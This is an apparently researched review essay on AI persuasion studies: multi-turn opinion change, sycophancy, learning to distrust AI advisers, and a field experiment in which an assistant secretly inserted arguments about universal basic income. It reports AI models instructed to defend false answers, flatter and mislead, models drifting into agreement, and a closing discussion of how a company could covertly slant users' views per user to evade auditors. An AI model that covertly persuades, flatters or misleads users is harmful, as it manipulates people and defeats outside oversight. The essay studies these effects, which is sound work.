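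The bias can also make longer conversations seem less persuasive, even if every extra turn persuades people further. A person who is convinced by the third turn may see nothing left to discuss, while someone who disagrees stays to argue. Adjusting for people's initial opinions removes only part of this bias, because it can't account for how they reacted to the first few messages.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to conversations of, say, two, ten or thirty turns. Researchers would have to compare people by the length they were assigned, including those who left early, because dropping them would bring back the same bias.

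One experiment comes close to assigning extra turns at random, although it was designed to test something else. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan talk for five turns with an AI that encouraged healthy eating. For some, the conversation included a second AI that was supposedly being persuaded alongside them, and some of this group first had five turns of small talk with it. Attitudes changed most when the second AI had made small talk and was then persuaded. When it had made the same small talk but was never persuaded, it held back attitude change. Both small-talk groups had the same number of turns, so the extra contact did not always make people more persuadable, and which AI they had got to know and what that AI then did mattered more.

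### Following opinion turn by turn

Researchers can ask the same people for their opinion repeatedly during a conversation, instead of comparing people who talked for different lengths of time. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" after every message from GPT-5. The standard conversation lasted four turns.

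In one study, researchers sorted 84 participants into two groups by how their opinions changed over time. In one group, 44 people barely changed their opinions. The other 40 shifted substantially early on, then moved partway back and settled. The early messages had most of the effect, whereas we would expect later messages to have more if people became easier to persuade as a conversation went on.

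This suggests that resistance grows, but is far from showing it. GPT-5 may have used its best arguments first. People who had already moved a long way had less room left to move on the scale. Some of the drift back could be random variation in the ratings, since a person whose rating happens to jump early will tend to give a more typical one next time. Asking people for their opinion after every message may also make them more careful than they would be in an ordinary chat. Four turns are also too few to show what happens in much longer conversations.

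Researchers could study much longer conversations cheaply by having AI models play the people being persuaded, but Moore and colleagues found that ordinary models are poor stand-ins. An AI judge scored the models' responses at about 65 out of 100 for how human they seemed, compared with 80 for real participants. A simulation that kept track of related beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81. That is promising, but these conversations were also short, and the judge was itself a model.

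### Arguing back

How much a long conversation persuades someone also depends on how much they argue back. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino describes experiments, run with a colleague, Jung, on whether people argue differently with an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

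The reason seems to be that people saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. People often argue back because they hope to change the other person's mind, and without that hope they defend their own view less.

Other research has found that it makes little difference whether people think they are talking to an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which the conversations worked whether or not participants recognised their partner as an AI. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* also reports little evidence that the AI's identity explained its persuasiveness. The topic might explain the difference. Anyone can think of a reason to exercise in the evening, so it matters whether they bother to say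 it, but someone faced with detailed evidence against a conspiracy theory may have no ready answer, whether they think a person or an AI is presenting it.

Tomaino's account does not show whether people argue less as a conversation goes on. If they gradually give up, they will resist later messages less, which would be a real increase in susceptibility. But they may instead discover that the chatbot does give way when they push back, and argue more.

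### The AI changes too

There is good evidence that chatbots shift towards the views of the people they talk to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either discussed a controversial topic with a chatbot that took a position or read a single statement written by an AI. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position changed more, moving towards theirs. Both changed more when the chatbot was given personal information about the participant, and both were most likely to shift after the participant told a personal story.

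Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested how it changes when a model has information from earlier contact with a user. A stored profile of the user was associated with 33% more agreement for Claude Sonnet 4, 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Records of actual conversations with the user had smaller effects, of 2%, 4% and 12% respectively. Made-up conversations also raised agreement in some models, so part of the effect may come from the additional text rather than from information about the user.

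All of these models are from 2025, and GPT 5.1, among the newest tested, showed no significant increase from either kind of information. Whether a current chatbot becomes more agreeable probably depends on the model and what it stores about its users, as well as on the length of the conversation.

As a chatbot becomes more agreeable, it gradually stops arguing for a different view, so it tends to reinforce what people already think and is less likely to change their minds. This may partly explain why participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues changed their views so little. The models in the Hackenburg studies had firm instructions to persuade, which may have kept them from becoming more agreeable.

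If the twentieth message in a conversation persuades someone less than the second, we can't tell from this alone whether the person has become more resistant or the AI has started making weaker arguments. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same pre-written message after either a short or a long conversation.

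## Do people learn when to distrust an AI adviser?

People can learn to distrust an AI adviser if they can tell when it is wrong, either because someone gives them the right answer or because they already know it. Otherwise, the adviser can be wrong repeatedly and lose little or none of its influence. Two sets of experiments support this, although their results seem to conflict. In one, an AI became less persuasive over ten quiz questions, even though nobody told participants which answers were right. In the other, participants who got no feedback were about as likely to follow an AI that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

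### Ten questions with an adviser that might mislead

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for a quiz of two-choice questions. One group of 180 took the quiz alone. About 350 people discussed each question by text chat with another participant, and a similar number discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful and that their partner might be an AI. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

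Quiz takers chose Claude's recommended answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Someone who ignored the advice would score about 50% on this measure, because the persuader argued for the right answer about half the time. Claude was about 13 points ahead on the first question, but its rate then fell by about 1 point per question while the human persuaders' rate did not change. At that pace, Claude would be about 4 points ahead by the tenth question.

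Quiz takers probably hadn't just become tired or more careful, because that should have changed their responses to human persuaders too, and those stayed steady. The change also isn't the wear-out that advertisers see when they repeat a message, because every question brought a new claim.

In a later revision of the paper, Schoenegger and colleagues separated true advice from false. Compliance with Claude's false advice fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while the fall for true advice was too small to distinguish from chance. They also found that compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had confidently resisted a false argument. Some of that gap may arise because people who resist one argument are more likely to resist the next. But that would also apply to people talking to human persuaders, and the researchers found no such drop among them.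 A follow-up in which 374 people talked to another model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline over the quiz.

### Five conversations, with and without the answers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,057 participants to test how feedback affects trust. Each participant had four conversations that gave the AI a good, mixed or bad record, then a fifth in which it disputed the participant's answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. The table shows how many participants switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

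| Experiment | Feedback | AI always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 123 students, unsure of their final answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: 128 students, unsure of their final answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: 106 students, sure of their final answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third: 97 students, sure of their final answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |

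The third experiment provides the best evidence, because people were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times. It was also a harder test for the AI, which always argued for the wrong answer to the final question, the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Without feedback, the AI with the bad record did 10 points better than the one with the good record, but with about 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

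Even with feedback, people learned less than they might have. In the first experiment, after participants found out four times in a row that the AI had argued for the wrong answer, 61% still switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. They had been unsure of their own answer, so they may have felt they had little else to base a decision on.

Another 217 participants in the third experiment got a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons. These hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but people learned which sources to trust in much the same way. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, compared with 6% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People don't seem to need a conversation to learn whether a source is reliable, as long as they can see whether its advice was right.

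Feedback can also teach people to correct for subtler flaws. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw how confident an AI was in its answer, guessed whether the answer was correct, and found out immediately. Their guesses improved with practice, as they learned how reliable the AI's stated confidence was.

People can judge an AI adviser's reliability correctly and still not act on that judgement. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the always-wrong AI at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, though most had just followed its advice. In the second, people without feedback correctly reported that the always-right AI had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but followed both equally often. Surveys that ask people whether they trust a chatbot may therefore exaggerate how well people have learned to resist its errors.

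### Can an adviser gain trust?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four conversations in which it had been right, it persuaded 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Bad advice had a clearer effect in the first experiment, where the success rate of the always-wrong AI fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations.

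This is partly because an adviser that already persuades 83% of people has little room to improve. When persuasion was harder, a good record seemed to help. In the third experiment, the always-right AI persuaded 67% of people who had seen feedback confirming its record, compared with 38% of people who had not. The fourth experiment also provides some evidence of a gain. The AI's final claims were false half the time, so the fairest comparison is with first conversations in which its claims were also false half the time. By that comparison, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the result was weaker when they used a different baseline.

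The third experiment therefore suggests one way contact with an AI can make people easier to persuade. Participants who had seen the AI give good advice became more likely to abandon a correct answer they had been sure of. Trusting an adviser with a good record is usually sensible, but that trust makes the adviser's occasional errors more persuasive.

### Checking an adviser against your own answers

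People without feedback can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 volunteers glimpsed two boxes of dots and judged which contained more. They then heard one of four recorded advisers and could revise their answer. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups learned to value advisers who were more accurate and advisers whose expressed confidence was a better guide to their accuracy.

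Pescetelli and Yeung think that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If you are sure of your answer, an adviser who disagrees with you is probably wrong, so it makes sense to give that adviser less weight next time. If you are unsure, the disagreement is weaker evidence that the adviser is wrong. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found a similar pattern for machine advice in three randomised experiments. When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it tended to agree with answers they felt confident about.

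This method works only if people know something about the subject. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the person and the adviser make their mistakes independently. If the person is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, the two will agree with probability:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong. The table shows how well agreement distinguishes a good adviser from a mediocre one.

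| How often the person is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who is right 90% of the time will see a gap of 24 points between the two advisers. Someone who is right 70% of the time will see a gap of only 12 points, which is harder to notice over a few questions, and someone who is guessing will see no gap. Paying attention to their own confidence helps, because people are usually right more often on the questions they feel sure about.

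The method can also fail when the adviser shares the person's mistakes, because agreement then makes the adviser seem more accurate than it is. A sycophantic chatbot would therefore seem very reliable to someone who used this method.

### Why the two results differ

The quiz takers found out the correct answers only at the end, so they got no feedback during the session, like the no-feedback groups in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But they already knew many of the answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, and on 12 of the 54 questions in the pool, more than 90% of them chose the correct answer. Some of the wrong options were invented, such as a moon-walker called Lassie Armstrong, and a quiz taker could see without help that an argument for that answer was wrong.

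Jones and colleagues used much harder questions, and participants initially got only about half of them right. One asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). The selection of questions also made it difficult to judge the adviser by agreement. In the first four conversations, participants had confidently chosen the right answer to two questions and the wrong answer to the other two, so an always-right adviser and an always-wrong one each agreed with them on two. This is like the bottom row of the table, and Jones and colleagues recognise that it may have stopped people learning from agreement.

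This probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two results. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when participants without feedback disagreed with the AI, it persuaded them of false answers 48% of the time and true answers 81% of the time. Even so, they trusted the always-wrong AI no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A quiz taker who remembers who first walked on the moon may be more willing to draw that conclusion than a student who has reasoned out what happens to the water in a pool. Unlike the students, quiz takers could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

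The two sets of experiments also measured persuasion differently. Schoenegger and colleagues did not ask for an answer before the chat, so their compliance rate includes people who would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway. Jones and colleagues recorded an initial answer and, in the results above, counted only people who disagreed with the AI and then switched. Claude's 67.5% in the quiz is therefore not directly comparable to the 67% for the always-right AI in the third experiment. Someone ignoring the advice in the quiz would still have picked the persuader's answer about 50% of the time, while the researchers estimated that under 3% of the students would have switched by chance.

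Claude's own behavior may also explain part of the decline in the quiz. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI abandoned the position it was supposed to defend in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones, almost always when that position was false. Part of this increase probably came from the third experiment, where the AI always spent the final conversation arguing with someone who was confident and right. But the researchers also suggest that models follow their instructions less well as a session gets longer. Claude, too, kept the whole session in memory. If it gave up on false answers more often in later questions, compliance with false advice would have fallen even if quiz takers had learned nothing.

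This would help explain why Claude's true advice lost little influence, since we would expect a larger loss if people had come to distrust Claude in general. Quiz takers may instead have started checking each claim more carefully, which would also have led them to reject more false advice while still accepting the true advice. The drop in compliance after someone resisted a false argument suggests that at least some of the change was in the quiz takers.

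### Recognising persuasive tactics

People might also resist an adviser because they have learned to recognise how it tries to persuade them. The marketing researchers Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994 that people learn persuaders' tactics through experience and use that knowledge to defend themselves. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest this could have happened in their quiz. Another AI model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive features of style or rhetoric in Claude's side of a quiz conversation, compared with 3.1 in a human persuader's. Claude also used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", while the human persuaders hedged about 40% more often.

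In the researchers' statistical analysis, these emphatic words accounted for part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders. That confidence may have backfired later, once people had seen Claude use it to defend an answer they knew was wrong. But the results don't fit well with the idea that people learned to discount its style in general. If they had, its true advice should also have become less persuasive.

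Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were poor at recognising that an adviser was trying to mislead them. Even with feedback, they thought the always-wrong AI was about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been following instructions to mislead (5.9). The odds that the AI would persuade a participant were also about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered them, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

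Being willing to think hard seems to protect people more than knowing the subject does. In the first three experiments, students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which fits the elaboration likelihood model. Students who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no more resistant, although they got more questions right before the conversations.

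### Why human advisers' records mattered less

In both sets of experiments, track record affected the AI's influence more than a human persuader's. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 263 people discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

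One explanation Jones and colleagues consider is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, so they rely more on its past accuracy than on a person's when judging future advice. If so, an adviser's influence might depend on whether people think it is an AI. About half the people with human partners in each set of experiments wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and neither team found a significant difference in how easily those people were persuaded. In the quiz, neither these people nor those who correctly identified their partner as human became significantly more resistant to false advice. These comparisons involved fairly few people, but they suggest that what the adviser writes matters more than whether people think it is an AI.

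Human advisers may also have got less credit for being right because they argued badly. Jones and colleagues found that human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who hears this may not trust the adviser much more after learning that the answer was correct.

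### Minutes of contact, not months

Both sets of experiments measured changes over minutes. The quiz study took about half an hour, and conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Neither team tested whether distrust lasted until the next day, or whether losing trust in an AI on one subject affected how people responded to it on another.

Months of use would give people more chances to catch a chatbot making mistakes, especially on subjects they know well. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and feedback may arrive late or never. If someone follows its career advice and doesn't get a job, they can't easily tell whether the advice was to blame. Employers can give clearer feedback to staff who review AI output if they mix some cases with known answers into the work.

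Everyday chatbots also make different kinds of mistakes from the AI in these experiments. The researchers told the AI to defend wrong answers, and in some conditions it did so every time. An everyday chatbot is right much more often and isn't usually told to mislead, so its users have fewer errors to learn from.

All the models in these experiments now have successors, and Jones and colleagues found that even two models released within months of each other behaved quite differently. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in 4.6% of the conversations in which it was defending a false answer, whereas GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 flattered people less often (in 8% of conversations, compared with 40%) but made misleading statements more often when arguing for a false answer (84%, compared with 66%). If newer models also defend false answers more consistently, people will find it harder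 to spot errors from the conversation alone and will depend more on outside feedback.

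## What do weeks of everyday AI use do to opinions?

Weeks of everyday chatbot use seem to change political opinions very little, even when someone has secretly instructed the chatbot to change them. The best evidence is a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, who gave people a working chatbot for about three months and let them choose what to discuss. The experiment is fairly good evidence of how much the chatbot changed opinions over that period, but much weaker evidence of whether people became easier to persuade.

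### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up to use an assistant the researchers had built. It worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by default, but users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import a document describing their preferences, so that the assistant's replies would be personalised from the start.

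Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant through paid weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks.

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view on universal basic income when it could | About autumn |
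| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view on universal basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

In the stealth group, the model had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences for or against universal basic income (UBI), whichever the user disagreed with, to conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the point fitted naturally. For users with no view, the side was chosen at random. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on topics of their choice.

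The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both main parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money.

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI before and after the chat listed in the table. About 81% of each group took part, so dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison between groups.

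### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

The stealth effect was 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the overt effect of 0.36 SD, and was barely distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.069. It narrowly passed the researchers' preregistered test, which checked only for movement in the intended direction. On the yes-or-no version, the stealth shift was 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the overt conversation, and could easily be due to chance.

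If small effects had accumulated, we would expect the difference between the stealth group and the others to grow over the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues asked one of the UBI questions in seven weekly surveys and found no clear rise. The weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence against a build-up, however. Only about a third of the stealth group had encountered any mention of UBI after five weeks, so there was little exposure to accumulate for most of the experiment. An effect that reached only 0.034 SD by the end would also be hard to detect in weekly estimates with margins of error of nearly 0.04.

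### Why the hints did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI at least once, but many did not. They therefore added a news story about the economy to everyone's daily digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share of the stealth group who had encountered UBI, but 40% still never did. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

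The researchers estimated the effect on people who did receive an argument by dividing the overall effect, 0.034 SD, by the share of people the hidden instruction had reached. Among people who took the final survey, being in the stealth group added 51 percentage points to the chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The resulting estimate, called a complier average causal effect, is 0.068 SD (0.067 if calculated from the rounded figures given here). It assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinion only through those conversations. If mentions of UBI that took no clear side also changed opinions, 0.068 is too high.

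Failure to receive an argument explains only part of the gap. It halved the effect, but people who did receive one still moved about a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation.

The arguments were also short and weak. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A short remark has room for few facts, and AI conversations seem to persuade largely by packing in information. The arguments against UBI were especially mild because they often began by acknowledging its benefits.

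Some of the stealth effect had probably faded by the final survey. Participants answered questions about the overt conversation minutes after it ended, while some had seen their last hint weeks before. The researchers planned to survey participants again four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but cancelled because the stealth effect was so small. If the overt effect faded as fast as the effect of GPT-4o conversations did in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is still about four times the stealth effect.

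An earlier trial on the same platform supports this account. In the third week of the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had randomly assigned either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced view. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

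Velez and colleagues argue from this trial that the platform could persuade people covertly once they were on the right subject. That seems right, but the instruction also gave the assistant much more freedom than the one about UBI did. The assistant could make its case throughout the conversation, steer web searches towards favourable evidence and leave out the harms. The larger effect may therefore be due as much to the stronger argument as to the guaranteed topic.

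### More openings, but no larger effect

The effect on opinion was no larger among people whose conversations were predicted to give the model more openings to raise UBI. Velez and colleagues made these predictions by rerunning each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added and counting how often the model raised UBI. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

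The experiment could have missed an effect of extra exposure. The stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, so if every conversation had contributed equally, each would have moved opinion by just under 0.03 SD. The top third had only about one more such conversation than the bottom third, and the experiment was not precise enough to detect a difference that small.

Another comparison is weak evidence that the amount of argument did matter. Points for UBI were easier for the model to work in than points against it, so people who started out opposed to UBI heard more about it. The stealth effect was 0.057 SD among these opponents and 0.022 SD among supporters. Opponents were not easier to persuade in general, since the overt conversation moved them by 0.22 SD and supporters by 0.42 SD. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference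 in stealth effects may well be chance.

### Familiar users, but no newcomers

None of these results shows whether using the assistant made people easier to persuade. By the final survey, everyone who had the overt conversation had been using the assistant for about twelve weeks, and the experiment had no randomly chosen group of new users to compare them with.

The overt conversation would also have been an imperfect test of familiarity, because people had it with a separate chatbot inside the survey. Any trust they had built up in their usual assistant may not have carried over to that chatbot.

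Another of the researchers' samples is a doubtful substitute for the missing newcomers. Before the launch, Velez and colleagues tested both models on 1,000 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. One conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. Both figures are well above the 0.36 SD in the field experiment, which might suggest that months of use had made people harder to persuade.

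But people were not randomly assigned to the two samples, so the groups may have differed in many ways before anyone talked to a chatbot. One group consisted of people who regularly take online studies, the other of voters who had answered an unexpected email. The conversations also took place months apart. Participants in the field experiment had answered questions about UBI repeatedly, which could have made their opinions firmer or encouraged them to give the same answer as before. Opinions may also have varied more in one sample than in the other, which would make the SD figures hard to compare.

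Researchers could have created a proper comparison by randomly assigning some participants to wait twelve weeks before starting. The experienced users and the newcomers would then have had the same overt conversation, ideally with the assistant the experienced users knew.

The existing data might support a narrower test. The researchers assigned people to the UBI groups independently of their groups in the social media trial, so they could check whether the overt conversation about UBI was more persuasive for people the assistant had earlier tried to persuade about social media. This would test whether covert persuasion on one subject makes people more open to persuasion on another, though it could detect only a large difference. It would not test the effect of spending more time with an assistant, because both groups had used it for the same length of time.

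There is only weak evidence that prior trust increased the stealth effect. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the assistant before the hints began and 0.021 SD among those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trust, like heavy use, was also not randomly assigned.

### Four weekly debates on one topic

Talk2AI, the Italian study, avoided the problem of rare exposure by having each participant discuss the same subject with an AI in four weekly conversations of ten turns each. The subject was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The results appear in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and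 colleagues, 2026).

Most people who reported strong conviction after the first conversation still did after the fourth, and large swings in conviction were rarer than if each person's later answers had been shuffled. Ratings of how much an opinion had changed varied more, and many were above the middle of the scale. So people often said a conversation had changed their opinion but remained convinced of what they had argued at the start.

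Carrillo and colleagues sensibly treat the second rating as a measure of how influenced people felt, not how much their beliefs changed. People can feel influenced because an argument impressed them, even if they don't accept its conclusion.

The stable convictions in Talk2AI also don't rule out a change during the first conversation, because participants gave their first rating after it. In the study by Moore and colleagues, most of the movement happened in the first few messages.

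The AI was also not trying to win people over to a particular view. Carrillo and colleagues report that each participant wrote at least 50 words about their position, and that the model had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in that text. For the rest of the conversation, the model had to keep its replies to about 100 words and stop the user from changing the subject. The website offered participants ready-made challenges to send, such as asking whether the AI was sure about what it had written. Someone encouraged to argue back like this every week may become harder to persuade than an ordinary user.

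Only 29% of registrants are in the final data, so the results are hard to generalise even to other Italians. People who found the debates annoying or pointless probably dropped out more often, which would make the remaining group unusually patient with AI. The study also had no comparison group without an AI.

The strongest psychological predictor of feeling influenced was trust in AI, which participants rated on a questionnaire before each conversation. Carrillo and colleagues' conclusion that AI persuades only certain susceptible people goes beyond their evidence. People who trust AI may be more likely to credit it with changing their minds, whether or not it did. Earlier conversations that participants found convincing may also have increased the trust they reported.

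People can rate an AI as persuasive without acting on its advice. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Talk2AI participants said only how they would divide an imaginary €100, so the study can't show whether feeling influenced changed their behaviour.

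AI can affect real donations when it is used for fundraising. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, an earlier version of their study of debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

### How often politics comes up

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the conversation is always about the issue being measured, but everyday conversations with AI usually aren't. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude over one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in a broad sense. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

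At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would talk about elections or voting about once every twenty weeks. The share was similar on the platform built by Velez and colleagues, where 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the coming midterm elections. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations there, abortion in 0.04%, and economic problems in 1.8%.

Political use rises well above such averages when voting takes place. On Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, according to *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026). More than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September rate. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. But in less prominent contests, including judicial races and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask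 for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote.

Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be mostly the politically engaged, whose minds are hard to change. That is plausible for an ordinary week, but it fits less well when a voter asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar judge on election morning. That voter probably has no strong opinion, has asked for advice, and will vote before any effect can fade. An experiment with a minor ballot measure in the final days of a campaign might therefore find a larger effect than one with eight weeks of hints about UBI.

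Large effects in experiments have not produced obvious large effects elsewhere, partly because AI rarely gets a chance to persuade people. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli (2026) says in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could be using it.

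An effect like the one in the field experiment would be very hard to spot outside a study, though. Velez and colleagues could barely detect it among more than 2,500 people, even though they knew who had received the hidden instruction. The absence of visible persuasion across an electorate is therefore good evidence against shifts of 20 percentage points, but not against shifts of 1 point. Small effects are also normal for political persuasion outside the laboratory. The researchers describe theirs as comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate.

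### Could a determined company do more?

A company that wanted to change its users' opinions could go further than Velez and colleagues did. It could have its chatbot raise a subject more than once per conversation, argue at greater length or rely on biased sources. It could also train the model to be more persuasive, while the researchers only added an instruction. Their estimate is therefore not an upper limit on the effect of covert persuasion.

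The usual argument is that users would notice an assistant trying to persuade them and leave. Even with the restrained version, stealth users were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) or was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by 0.11 SD, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

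However, participants' behavior did not match what they said they would do. The stealth group sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks and trusted the assistant about as much. Participants were paid for ten conversations a week, which may have kept dissatisfied users from leaving, so we can't infer from the experiment how many customers a real company would lose. People might also stay with a service that had become slightly less appealing if it held years of their conversations.

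More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. Participants found the overt chat far more biased than a chat about autumn, by 1.28 SD. Similarly, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball in May 2025, the press soon reported it.

A company could avoid repeatedly bringing up one topic by leaning slightly to the left or right whenever politics came up, and no single answer would need to stand out. Its opportunities would still be limited. In the September week, 5.75% of all conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, less than twice the share in which the stealth assistant mentioned UBI. This comparison is rough because the two platforms had different users. The company would also be dividing those opportunities among many issues, so it might move opinion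 less on each.

Velez and colleagues argue that a broad slant would be easier for outsiders to catch, because they could send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes in its answers. That should work if everyone gets the same slant, but it would work less well if a company chose the direction of the argument for each user, as the researchers did. An auditor with a fresh account might then see nothing unusual, and would need access to the hidden instructions or to real users' conversations.

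## Do trust and attachment grow with use, and do they open people to influence?

Regular use can make people more attached to an AI, at least when the conversations are personal, but there is little evidence that attachment makes them easier to persuade. The worry about familiar chatbots assumes that use increases people's trust in the AI or attachment to it, and that this trust or attachment makes its later messages more persuasive. Several large randomised trials address the first assumption. The evidence for the second is mostly correlations and a few experiments on related questions.

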